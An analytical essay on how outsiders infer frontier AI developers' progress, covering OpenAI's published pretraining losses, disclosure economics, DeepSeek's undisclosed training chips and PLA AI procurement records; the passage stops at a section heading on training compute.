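On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which developers normally keep private, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that none will cross until they can monitor their models better.

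Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, takes the negative natural logarithm and averages the results:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI tested on its own unpublished code, which it kept out of the training data, so contamination is much less of a worry than with public benchmarks.

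According to KIberblick, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Current models are below 0.8, and the newer model that solved open mathematics problems is at about 0.76. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37 percent chance, and the newer model gives it 47 percent. That gain of ten percentage points spans the whole period from the first ChatGPT to the proofs of 2026.

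*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

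Because the plot uses release dates, a change in release lag could account for some of the acceleration. If OpenAI had cut its lag by two months over the last eight months of releases, those releases would represent ten months of progress, and the recent rate would drop to about 0.125 a year. That would still be more than five times the old rate, so release lag alone can't explain the acceleration.

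Measurement problems may also explain the shape of the graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and an uncorrected graph would hide some of the progress made in 2024. That could make the early part of the line too flat, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

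gw's explanation is more mundane and relies only on public information. OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power that it had not yet exploited. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another large training run. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and took off with GPT-5.3, whose first version came out in February. gw doesn't insist that the explanation is right, but considers it the one that others have to beat.

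The published losses fit two explanations for the steep fall, and the difference matters a lot to a rival. If OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed work, the fall should end once it has cleared the backlog. If its own AI is speeding up the research, the fall could continue or become steeper.

### What a rival could infer

A competitor could learn from the record that OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts its code better than GPT-6.2 does. It could also learn that pretraining is producing gains again, which matters to any developer deciding how to use its computing power. The competitor could even try to forecast when further important abilities will appear. Pachocki expects them when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which abilities they will be. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about four and a half to six months.

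The same rate gives a rough estimate of how far an unreleased model is ahead of a released one. A difference of 0.01 in loss represents a little over three weeks of progress at the recent pace but five and a half months at the old pace, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which pace the analyst thinks will hold.

Anthropic could not say how its models compare with OpenAI's. Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. According to The Rupture Brief, he pointed out that each company tests on its own code, so the two scales can't be compared. One company's code may be more predictable than the other's. An outsider can compare how the two curves bend, but not how high they are or how fast they fall.

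OpenAI's graph also doesn't show how much computing went into each model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against that amount. Without that, a rival can't tell how much of the improvement came from more chips and how much from better methods. The distinction matters to a company with few chips, which could hope to copy the methods but couldn't match the spending.

The largest omission is what happens after pretraining. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 149. A rival who saw only the losses would have missed the advance from chatbots to reasoning models.

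In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that when pretraining loss is held constant, open-weight reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rise 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. If it does, about half of OpenAI's recent progress wouldn't show up in its pretraining loss.

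The record also doesn't give OpenAI's release lag. The graph plots the internal model at its evaluation date because it has no release date yet. If OpenAI releases the model, the time from evaluation to release will give a minimum value for the lag, a.

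## Do developers choose what to disclose so as to mislead rivals?

OpenAI published its pretraining losses even though Pachocki expected competitors to learn from them. Other developers have stopped publishing facts they used to share. When a developer withholds a fact, an analyst has to decide whether the developer is hiding a weakness or a strength. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, using the example of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does.

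### Why silence looks like weakness

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can conceal what he knows about his product but can't lie about it, because the customer can check. The customer assumes that he conceals only bad news, so his best policy is to conceal nothing. Economists call this basic result unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed it independently in 1981, according to lecture notes from Duke University (2025).

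Suppose the quality of AI developers' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can prove its own model's quality for free. The audience values a silent developer's model at the average for all silent developers. If only developers above 90 published, the silent ones would average 45, so everyone between 45 and 90 would gain by publishing. Once they did, the silent ones would average 22.5, and those above 22.5 would publish too. This continues until every developer except the worst has published.

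Publishing usually costs something, such as staff time or a useful hint to a competitor. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides, gives the rule for that case. A developer publishes only if its quality is at least T, where

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

Here c is the cost of disclosure. The left side is what a developer exactly at the threshold T gets by publishing, and the right side is what it gets by staying silent, which is the average quality of developers at or below T. If quality is spread evenly from 0, that average is T/2. A cost of 10 then gives T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20. Only developers below 20 stay silent, and the audience values their models at 10. A developer at 30 nets 20 by publishing and would get 10 by staying silent. The threshold in this example is always double the cost, so at a cost of 50 it would be 100 and nobody would publish.

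The argument also assumes that the audience knows the developer has something to report. A developer that never ran a test is silent too, and one with a bad result can hide behind that possibility. Suppose publishing is free again but there is a one-in-ten chance that a developer hasn't measured its model. The average quality of silent developers is then a mixture of untested models, which average 50, and tested models below T:

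T = [0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [0.1 + 0.9 × (T/100)]

The solution is about 24, so a small doubt about whether the developer has any results lets it withhold more bad results than a disclosure cost of 10 does.

Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, much as developers choose benchmarks for a release announcement. A sensible customer assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst fact reported.

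### When strength is worth hiding

Unravelling fails when part of the audience punishes strength. Suppose a regulator or an aggressive rival makes any developer shown to be above 80 lose 60 points. Even a developer with a perfect model then gets only 40 by publishing. If all the developers above 80 stay silent, the audience can't tell them apart from weak developers who also stay silent, and only those between about 43 and 80 publish. The audience values a silent developer at about 43, so the strongest developers do better by staying silent. Nearly a third of the silent developers are above 80, so the audience can no longer infer that a silent developer is weak.

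In the slides, Smith attributes a similar result to a 1990 model by Wagenhofer, in which a firm with a hostile opponent may disclose only moderate values. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the economists Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe a model that produces the same pattern, but only when a firm both dislikes risk and doesn't know what its audience wants. Firms with extreme values stay silent because disclosure would please one audience and alarm another. Bond and Zeng cite research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

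Smith also distinguishes two kinds of good news. News of something that benefits only the firm, such as progress with its own technology, may lead competitors to produce less, so the firm wants to announce it. News of an opportunity open to everyone attracts competitors. For an AI developer, a high score is mostly the first kind, while news that a new training method works may also lead rivals to copy it.

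Z.ai did not report cyber results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI later found that the model was closer to the American frontier in cyber than it was overall. An analyst who always treats missing results as a sign of weakness could therefore go wrong. Z.ai may have wanted to avoid advertising a dangerous ability, or it may never have run the tests.

### Showing and hiding military capabilities

States face a similar choice with weapons. A weapon can deter only an enemy who knows about it, but that knowledge also lets the enemy prepare. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States was very good at this but kept it secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. The Soviets did so after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the Americans needed years to recover even part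 of the ability.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it isn't unique and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. In 1983, for example, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. Other American systems could do similar work, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures. The disclosure exposed Soviet lies about the shooting and gave up little military advantage.

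Holmes's *Article Review 145* (2020) argues that a state can often show what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* adds that a partial disclosure may lead a competitor to waste money on defences against something it only half understands.

Many AI disclosures fit Holmes's description. Anthropic, for example, published Mythos Preview's test results but not the model. A test score gives rivals a target but little help in reaching it. Published weights help rivals much more, since they can run the model, study it and build on it.

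The comparison with weapons is weaker for training methods. When a rival copies a method, the original developer loses its lead but can still use the method, whereas the American submarine trackers lost some of their ability to track. Software flaws that an AI model has found are a closer match, because they are useful to an attacker only until someone fixes them. A government that holds such flaws has good reason to hide them, so public cyber scores are weak evidence of what its hackers could do. Companies also have less use for deterrence than states do, and most of what they publish is meant to sell something.

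### The missing fission papers

The best-known inference from a lack of scientific publications came from Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously. In 1942 he noticed that recent American, British and German physics journals contained nothing about fission. According to Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, he correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge action on uranium.

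The silence was deliberate, at least in America, and hard to arrange. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began pressing colleagues in early 1939 to keep work on chain reactions out of print. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilard and his allies proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. A French team under Frédéric Joliot published anyway. Its members disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would keep the agreement and feared that others would publish first and get the credit. More than a year passed before the physicists' self-censorship was fairly complete.

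How much Flyorov could learn from the silence depended on how likely it was with and without a secret program. In terms of odds,

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | program) / P(silence | no program)

Suppose 90 percent of countries with a program were silent about it. A country's silence would multiply the odds that it had a program by nine if 10 percent of countries without one were also silent, but by only 1.8 if half of them were.

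In Flyorov's case the ratio was probably high. In March 1939 alone, three groups had discovered that fission releases neutrons, and all three soon published, so a complete absence of fission papers was a striking change. But the war could also have explained the silence without any secrecy. According to The New York Review of Books, Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing war work, and their foreign colleagues might have done the same. The silence also couldn't show how far each program had got, since German journals had gone quiet too and Germany never built a bomb.

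Flyorov's reasoning was sound, but his letter may not have changed much because Soviet leaders had better evidence from spies. A spy in London had already confirmed to Moscow in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Igor Golovin, who took part in the Soviet bomb project, said it was unclear why the government had reconsidered the bomb, though he believed Flyorov's letter might have played some role.

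An analyst of AI programs can use silence in the same way when a developer or a whole field abruptly stops publishing something it had published regularly. If a company has never named its chips or published its methods, their absence from another paper adds almost no information.

### What DeepSeek admitted and left out

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it wrote that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). CAISI, testing V4 independently, estimated a longer lag of eight months, which suggests that DeepSeek was not understating the model to make American companies complacent. DeepSeek's own benchmark scores made V4 look closer to the frontier than its written estimate did.

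DeepSeek had little to gain from a bolder claim, because anyone could download V4 and test it. It could also truthfully admit to a lag while claiming that V4 Pro beat every other open-weight model, which matters more to customers who want to run a model on their own machines. DeepSeek also admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, who would soon have noticed the shortage anyway. The admission was hardly useful for misleading Washington, since Chris McGuire, a fellow at the council, cited it as evidence of how much DeepSeek depends on American technology.

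McGuire points out that DeepSeek named its training chips in the paper on V3, V4's predecessor, but not in the report on V4. US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. The omission is more informative because DeepSeek had named its chips before.

DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, reportedly at Beijing's direction. If it had also trained V4 entirely on Huawei chips, it would have had strong reasons to say so, because that would have pleased Beijing and suggested that American export controls had failed. By the unravelling argument, its silence is fairly good evidence that it trained V4 on at least some foreign chips.

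DeepSeek's silence about its chips is much weaker evidence of smuggling. The company might have been just as reluctant to name Nvidia chips that it had bought legally before the rules tightened or rented abroad. Naming them would have undercut Beijing's promotion of Huawei and might have drawn American attention to a supplier. The officials' assertion is separate evidence and may rest on secret sources, but the public can't judge how good those sources are. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the council, writes that DeepSeek "likely" used smuggled chips. If he relies on the same officials, his judgment isn't independent evidence.

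### The delayed releases of spring 2026

In early April 2026, several Chinese developers that had been publishing weights freely were holding models back. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six: MiniMax-M2.7, three versions of GLM-5, Qwen3.6 and MiMo-V2-Pro. The developers said the models needed more work and would become open source later. The article suggested three possible explanations: pressure from regulators, a shared conclusion that open releases gave too much away to Western competitors, or coordination among the companies.

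The article offers no direct evidence for any of them. Three of the six models came from Z.ai, so the pattern involved only four companies, and almost any company would explain a delay by saying "we are still improving it." Later releases are also evidence against a lasting turn away from open weights. DeepSeek published V4's weights later that month, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly in June. The weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were delayed by only about two weeks that summer, and Chinese companies had already kept some flagships closed, such as Qwen3-Max.

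Developers also have a commercial reason to delay publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and undercut the developer's price. Holding them back for a few weeks lets the developer sell access without that competition while the model is new. The delay does little to hide the model's ability, because a rival can buy access and test it. A developer that wanted to conceal a strong model would have to keep it off the market, which would lengthen its release lag and reduce its sales.

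### Other audiences

Rivals read everything a developer publishes, but they are seldom the readers it most wants to influence.

| Audience | What it wants or fears | What the developer is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Progress and future revenue | Publish its best scores and hopeful forecasts |
| Customers | Ability, reliability and a low price | Compare itself with competitors it can beat |
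| Recruits | Interesting work and recognition | Publish papers and release weights |
| Beijing, for a Chinese developer | Independence from American technology | Stress Huawei chips and play down Nvidia ones |
| US export-control officials | A stronger China built on American chips | Say little about chips and suppliers |
| Rivals | Methods they can copy | Show results but keep the methods private |

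Investors, customers and recruits all reward strength, so developers have more reason to exaggerate their results than to play them down. Donahue's comparison of developers' scores with independent ones is consistent with this. Developers have more reason to keep quiet about chips and methods. An analyst should therefore expect a developer to publish flattering scores and omit details about how a model was made, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone abroad.

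Export-control officials are the main exception, because they may respond to Chinese success with tighter rules. A Chinese developer could in theory benefit from appearing weaker than it is. But the same public model would have to look weak to officials and strong to customers.

American companies have their own interests in how the public sees Chinese progress. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. If the accusation is right, Chinese developers can come close to American models without being as skilled as the Americans who built them, which would reassure American companies' investors. The accusation also strengthens the case for government protection. Jessica Brandt, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes considering sanctions and trade restrictions against the companies responsible. American companies can also cite close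 Chinese competition to argue against any rule that would slow them down. These motives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the accusations false, and the American companies are well placed to know how outsiders use their services.

Supporters of export controls can also read almost any result as evidence for their view. McGuire treats V4's distance from the frontier as a sign that the controls are working, and its quality as a sign that China is still exploiting gaps in them. Both may be true. But supporters could also have cited a better V4 as a reason to close the gaps, or a worse one as a reason to keep the controls, so V4's score is a weak test of the policy.

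### Selective truths and false statements

A plausible motive is enough to explain a selective disclosure, but showing that a developer lied requires a specific statement and evidence that contradicts it. If DeepSeek were proved to have trained V4 on smuggled chips, that would be a serious violation, but it wouldn't make the V4 report false, because DeepSeek named no chips in it. CAISI's estimate of eight months doesn't prove that DeepSeek's estimate was a lie either, since the two used different benchmarks. LeCun's remark that Meta's team had "fudged" Llama 4's results is closer to evidence of deception, but it concerned an American company, and the people most likely to be misled were customers and other developers comparing models.

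Milgrom's salesman can't lie because the customer can check what he says. Outsiders can check claims about a downloadable model's performance in much the same way, but they can't easily check which chips trained it, how much the training cost (as with DeepSeek's figure for V3) or what the developer has running in-house. False claims on those subjects could go undetected for much longer, so an analyst should look for independent evidence before relying on what a developer says about them.

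Governments have deceived rivals about technology. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while allegedly feeding it false details about how. The Americans knew what to falsify because French intelligence had obtained a file showing which Western technology the KGB wanted. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Much of the public account comes from a man who helped design the deception. No similar testimony supports a charge of deception over V4 or the delayed releases, though an insider might not speak for years.

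## What do papers, patents, job postings and procurement notices add?

The Chinese army's purchase requests can help establish whether it uses DeepSeek's models, which testing the models can't do. Some of the requests it published in 2023 and 2024 asked suppliers to install DeepSeek models. CSET has based much of its work on such records, which name the organisations that work for the military and describe what it wants from them. Papers, patents and job adverts reveal more about the people and companies involved.

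These records also serve a different purpose from release announcements, which developers write to impress investors and customers. An army that wants a working product has to tell suppliers what to build, and a company that wants a data-centre engineer has to advertise for one. A misleading notice would attract the wrong bids or applicants, so outright deception is less likely, although the army or company can still be vague or publish nothing.

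### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

CSET identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The records came from state-owned defence companies and units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). AI made up about 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November of that year. That percentage appears to refer to the roughly 18,300 contracts that the South China Morning Post mentions, and the other records were presumably other kinds of notices. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 percent appeared on US sanctions or export-control lists.

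McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) wrote *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, about Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. They used a much larger set of 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. An award notice names the winner and usually gives the price. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where they could, then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more.

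| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Newer vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the state-owned companies' total and average contract values and the share of their contracts without a price.

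The PLA's traditional suppliers still lead. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and drones, won 90. Eleven of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Newer vendors won almost half of the contracts in the table but only about a quarter of the money, so whether Beijing has opened its defence market depends partly on whether one counts contracts or money. The table also leaves out some 1,200 organisations that won one contract each, which McFaul and colleagues didn't classify. Together they won about 40 percent of all the contracts.

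The "newer vendors", which the study calls nontraditional vendors, are companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of them started after 2010, but some have close ties to the state, so the data are better evidence that the PLA buys from young companies than that it buys from independent ones. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, separated from the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2021, but iFlytek executives remained among its ultimate owners. Another, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, received investment from two regional governments, and its founder was a former deputy chief engineer of a state aircraft design institute.

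The names in the notices are often more useful than the totals. An American university vetting a Chinese partner might consult the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's China Defence Universities Tracker. It rates East China Normal University as low risk, but the university won five of the AI-related contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate. Beijing University of Technology, which isn't in the tracker, won three, including one for hardware to guide drone swarms.

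### From a request to a working system

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA issues these at an earlier stage of buying, to describe what it wants and invite bids. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to detect American ships and submarines, recognise people by their walk, or make and spot deepfakes. Most had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments and that the PLA may not have expected each one to succeed.

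A procurement request is good evidence of what the army wants, and a contract award also shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Other evidence is needed to show that the system arrived, worked or entered service. Probasco and colleagues had no information about how well any of the systems performed. Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 drone is clearly in service, for example, because the PLA Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

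Differences between samples are also hard to interpret. When CSET compared American and Chinese military contracts from 2020, neither side seemed to have bought much AI for command and control, though CSET cautioned that its data or method might explain this. The PLA's requests from 2023 and 2024 include many for software to help commanders make decisions. Its priorities may have changed, or the earlier sample may have missed such software.

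### What the public notices leave out

Public notices are a biased sample of military buying. They exclude classified purchases, and the 9,000 requests included no major weapons systems. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes so much detail partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. If so, newer vendors probably win a smaller share of all contracts than of public ones, because the PLA can deal privately with the state companies it already knows. A vendor may disappear from the notices as it becomes more important, since success in a public tender can lead to invitation-only contracts.

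The prices are incomplete too. The 2,090 award notices that listed a price total $535.5 million over two years, or about $270 million a year. CSET's 2020 study estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. If that estimate was roughly right, the priced notices cover only a small part of the total, because spending is unlikely to have fallen by five-sixths since then.

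The number of AI-related PLA contract awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a 20 percent increase, although the study reports 16 percent. The PLA may have bought more AI, or it may have published more of its notices.

All these counts also depend on what "AI-related" means. McFaul and colleagues first searched the notices for AI terms, then sorted them by checking project titles against a longer list of words, including "data", "server", "analysis" and "simulation". A language model classified each notice separately, and a person decided whenever the two results differed. This check should have removed many false matches, but the definition covered data processing and any hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI, so an ordinary-looking data project could qualify.

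A narrower search gives a much smaller total. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched more than 850,000 PLA records since 2020 for two Chinese words, which it translates as "smart" and "intelligence", and found 1,617 tenders. CSET found several times as many requests in two years. Searching for those words can also overcount or undercount AI purchases. The PLA's official goal of "intelligentised" warfare gives officers a reason to call ordinary equipment intelligent, while a request for a target-recognition algorithm may not use either word.

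### Papers, citations and patents

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory sorts the world's research papers by subject in its Map of Science, where an analyst can look up which countries, institutes and authors publish most on each topic. Until December 2025, the map grouped papers by citation alone. The Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* reports that this could put unrelated papers together just because one cited another.

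The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the map's data describes the new method. A language model converts each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Software links papers by similarity of text and by citation, then tries many ways of dividing the network into clusters. It keeps the division with the highest modularity, which measures how many more links fall inside clusters than chance would produce. This division has about 91,000 clusters.

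Only papers more than 1,000 days old help determine the clusters. Newer papers go into the existing cluster they have the strongest links to. At the last full update, in December 2025, the cut-off fell in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, so a line of research that began after GPT-4 can't have its own cluster yet.

Papers count towards a country according to where their authors work. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a related tool, explains that a paper counts once for every country where at least one author has an affiliation. A paper by ten researchers in the United States and one in Beijing counts equally for both countries, and a paper by a Chinese citizen working at Stanford counts as American. The Almanac can also show only the most-cited tenth of each year's papers.

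The table below combines figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* and ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

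Chinese AI papers receive more citations in total than American ones, but the average American paper receives about 50% more than the average Chinese one. Even so, China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

A paper count can't show how good a frontier model is. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities built one, and developers released 80 without their training code. A capable model adds nothing to the count if its developer publishes no paper, and DeepSeek's report on V4 counts the same as a student's first conference paper. Citations also take time to build up, and by then the model may be obsolete. Author affiliations can reveal military research, as in CSET's work on papers by PLA authors, but only if the military lets its researchers publish.

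Patent counts depend on the software that decides which patents are about AI. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.5 percent of the patents flagged by the US patent office's classifier are really about AI (its precision), and that the classifier flags 37.5 percent of real AI patents (its recall). If there were 1,000 real AI patents, it would find 375 of them and wrongly flag about 550 other patents.

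Fang and colleagues trained a better classifier, with a precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 91.3 percent on hand-labelled American patents. They could check its results for Chinese patents only indirectly, by testing whether the flagged patents cited American AI patents and used similar vocabulary. They found that large private companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google dominate American AI patenting, while universities and state-owned companies play a larger part in China. Chinese inventors also rely more on recent American work than Americans do on Chinese work. These findings help an analyst decide which Chinese institutions to watch, but they don't show how well anyone's models perform.

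### Careers and job adverts

DeepSeek's papers are more useful for their author lists. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 researchers behind the company's seven main papers, up to the V4 report. They found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent, depending on the careers of the 85 whose affiliations they couldn't find. Even at 41 percent, DeepSeek relied heavily on people who had never worked or studied abroad, so American limits on Chinese students and researchers could have affected only part of its team.

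Job adverts show what a company plans to do next. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax and Moonshot were also hiring people to help set up data centres. ByteDance asked for skills with Nvidia's software, which showed that it still used Nvidia chips. The adverts didn't reveal how much computing power any company had, or whether it rented any abroad.

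In job adverts, Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones. Part of this gap arises because student-recruitment adverts without a stated requirement were counted as zero. Among adverts that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, which narrows the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1. Chinese companies do seem to hire less experienced people, though the people they hire may be quite different from the applicants their adverts describe.

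A single advert can also hint at an unannounced product. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) gives the example of an advert for a camera software engineer, which suggests a device with a camera. The company may later cancel the device, and it will probably take down the advert once it fills the post. Epoch AI keeps a record by saving Anthropic's and OpenAI's adverts every day, according to its *Leading AI companies*.

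### The companies that databases miss

Analysts often count a country's AI companies by searching a commercial database for an "AI" label. In *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021) tested how many companies this method misses. They used language software to search 235,000 Chinese web documents for organisations linked to AI in the text. Chinese-speaking reviewers then checked a sample and confirmed 888 companies.

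Two commercial databases, Crunchbase and PEData, together contained 857 of the 888 companies (97 percent), but only 184 of the 888 (21 percent) had an AI label or a description that mentioned AI. The software could have been wrong about the other 704, so the researchers checked 40 of them by hand and found that 28 were Chinese companies with meaningful AI activity. If that proportion holds, about 490 of the 704 were active in AI, and the databases would have labelled only a little over a quarter of the real AI companies in the sample.

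The test used a broad definition of AI activity. The companies without a label included the television maker Sichuan Changhong and an electric-car company, which few people would call AI companies. Leaving them out wouldn't matter much to an analyst looking for developers of frontier models, but it would to one studying how widely Chinese industry uses AI.

The choice of source also changes comparisons between countries. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (ITIF, 2024), from a Washington think tank, used Crunchbase data to count 1,944 Chinese AI companies and 9,500 American ones. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) gives an official Chinese institute's count of 6,003 Chinese companies and 13,725 American ones in September 2025. America has almost five times as many AI companies as China in the first count and 2.3 times as many in the second. Some of the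 difference may be real growth, but the number of Chinese AI companies is unlikely to have tripled in little more than a year.

### Sources that have closed

Some of this evidence has become harder to get from outside China. The Emerging Technology Observatory can no longer use data from CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic papers, so many Chinese-language publications have dropped out of its Map of Science. The Observatory says Chinese policies have made such data hard to get. Its Research Almanac now covers only papers with an English title or abstract. Comparing Chinese output before and after the loss of CNKI data could therefore show a decline even if output had not fallen.

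Probasco and colleagues write that the procurement requests they studied are also no longer accessible online, and they don't cite individual documents because the material is sensitive. Readers therefore can't check their quotations against the originals, whereas CSET published its contract data from 2020. Old tenders can vanish for ordinary reasons, such as a website redesign, so their disappearance doesn't prove a deliberate clampdown. But if new notices become scarce as well, analysts will struggle to tell whether the PLA is buying less AI or publishing less about it.

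Other official Chinese sources remain open. Companies that launch AI tools with a large potential effect on the public must register them with the internet regulator. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* points out that the register is public and covers state laboratories and little-known companies as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The register could help fill the gaps in commercial databases, though a tool built only for the army wouldn't have to appear in it.

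## What do chips, training compute and distillation show about a program's own strength?

An AI program's pace depends partly on how much computing power it has and how well it uses it. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to either. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025, and their ECI scores in Epoch AI's December 2025 data are effectively equal, at 139.3 and 138.7. Yet Epoch estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much computation to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1.

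A developer can reach a given score by using more chips, using better training methods, or distilling a stronger rival's models. Most developers probably combine all three, but the mix affects their later progress. A developer that relies on chips should keep improving as long as it can get more. One with better methods could overtake the leader, at least until others copy those methods. One that depends on distillation can follow closely, but it will struggle to pass the models it learns from and will slow down if their owners block its access.

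In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). He could be right only if distillation is the main source of Chinese progress.

### Estimating training compute

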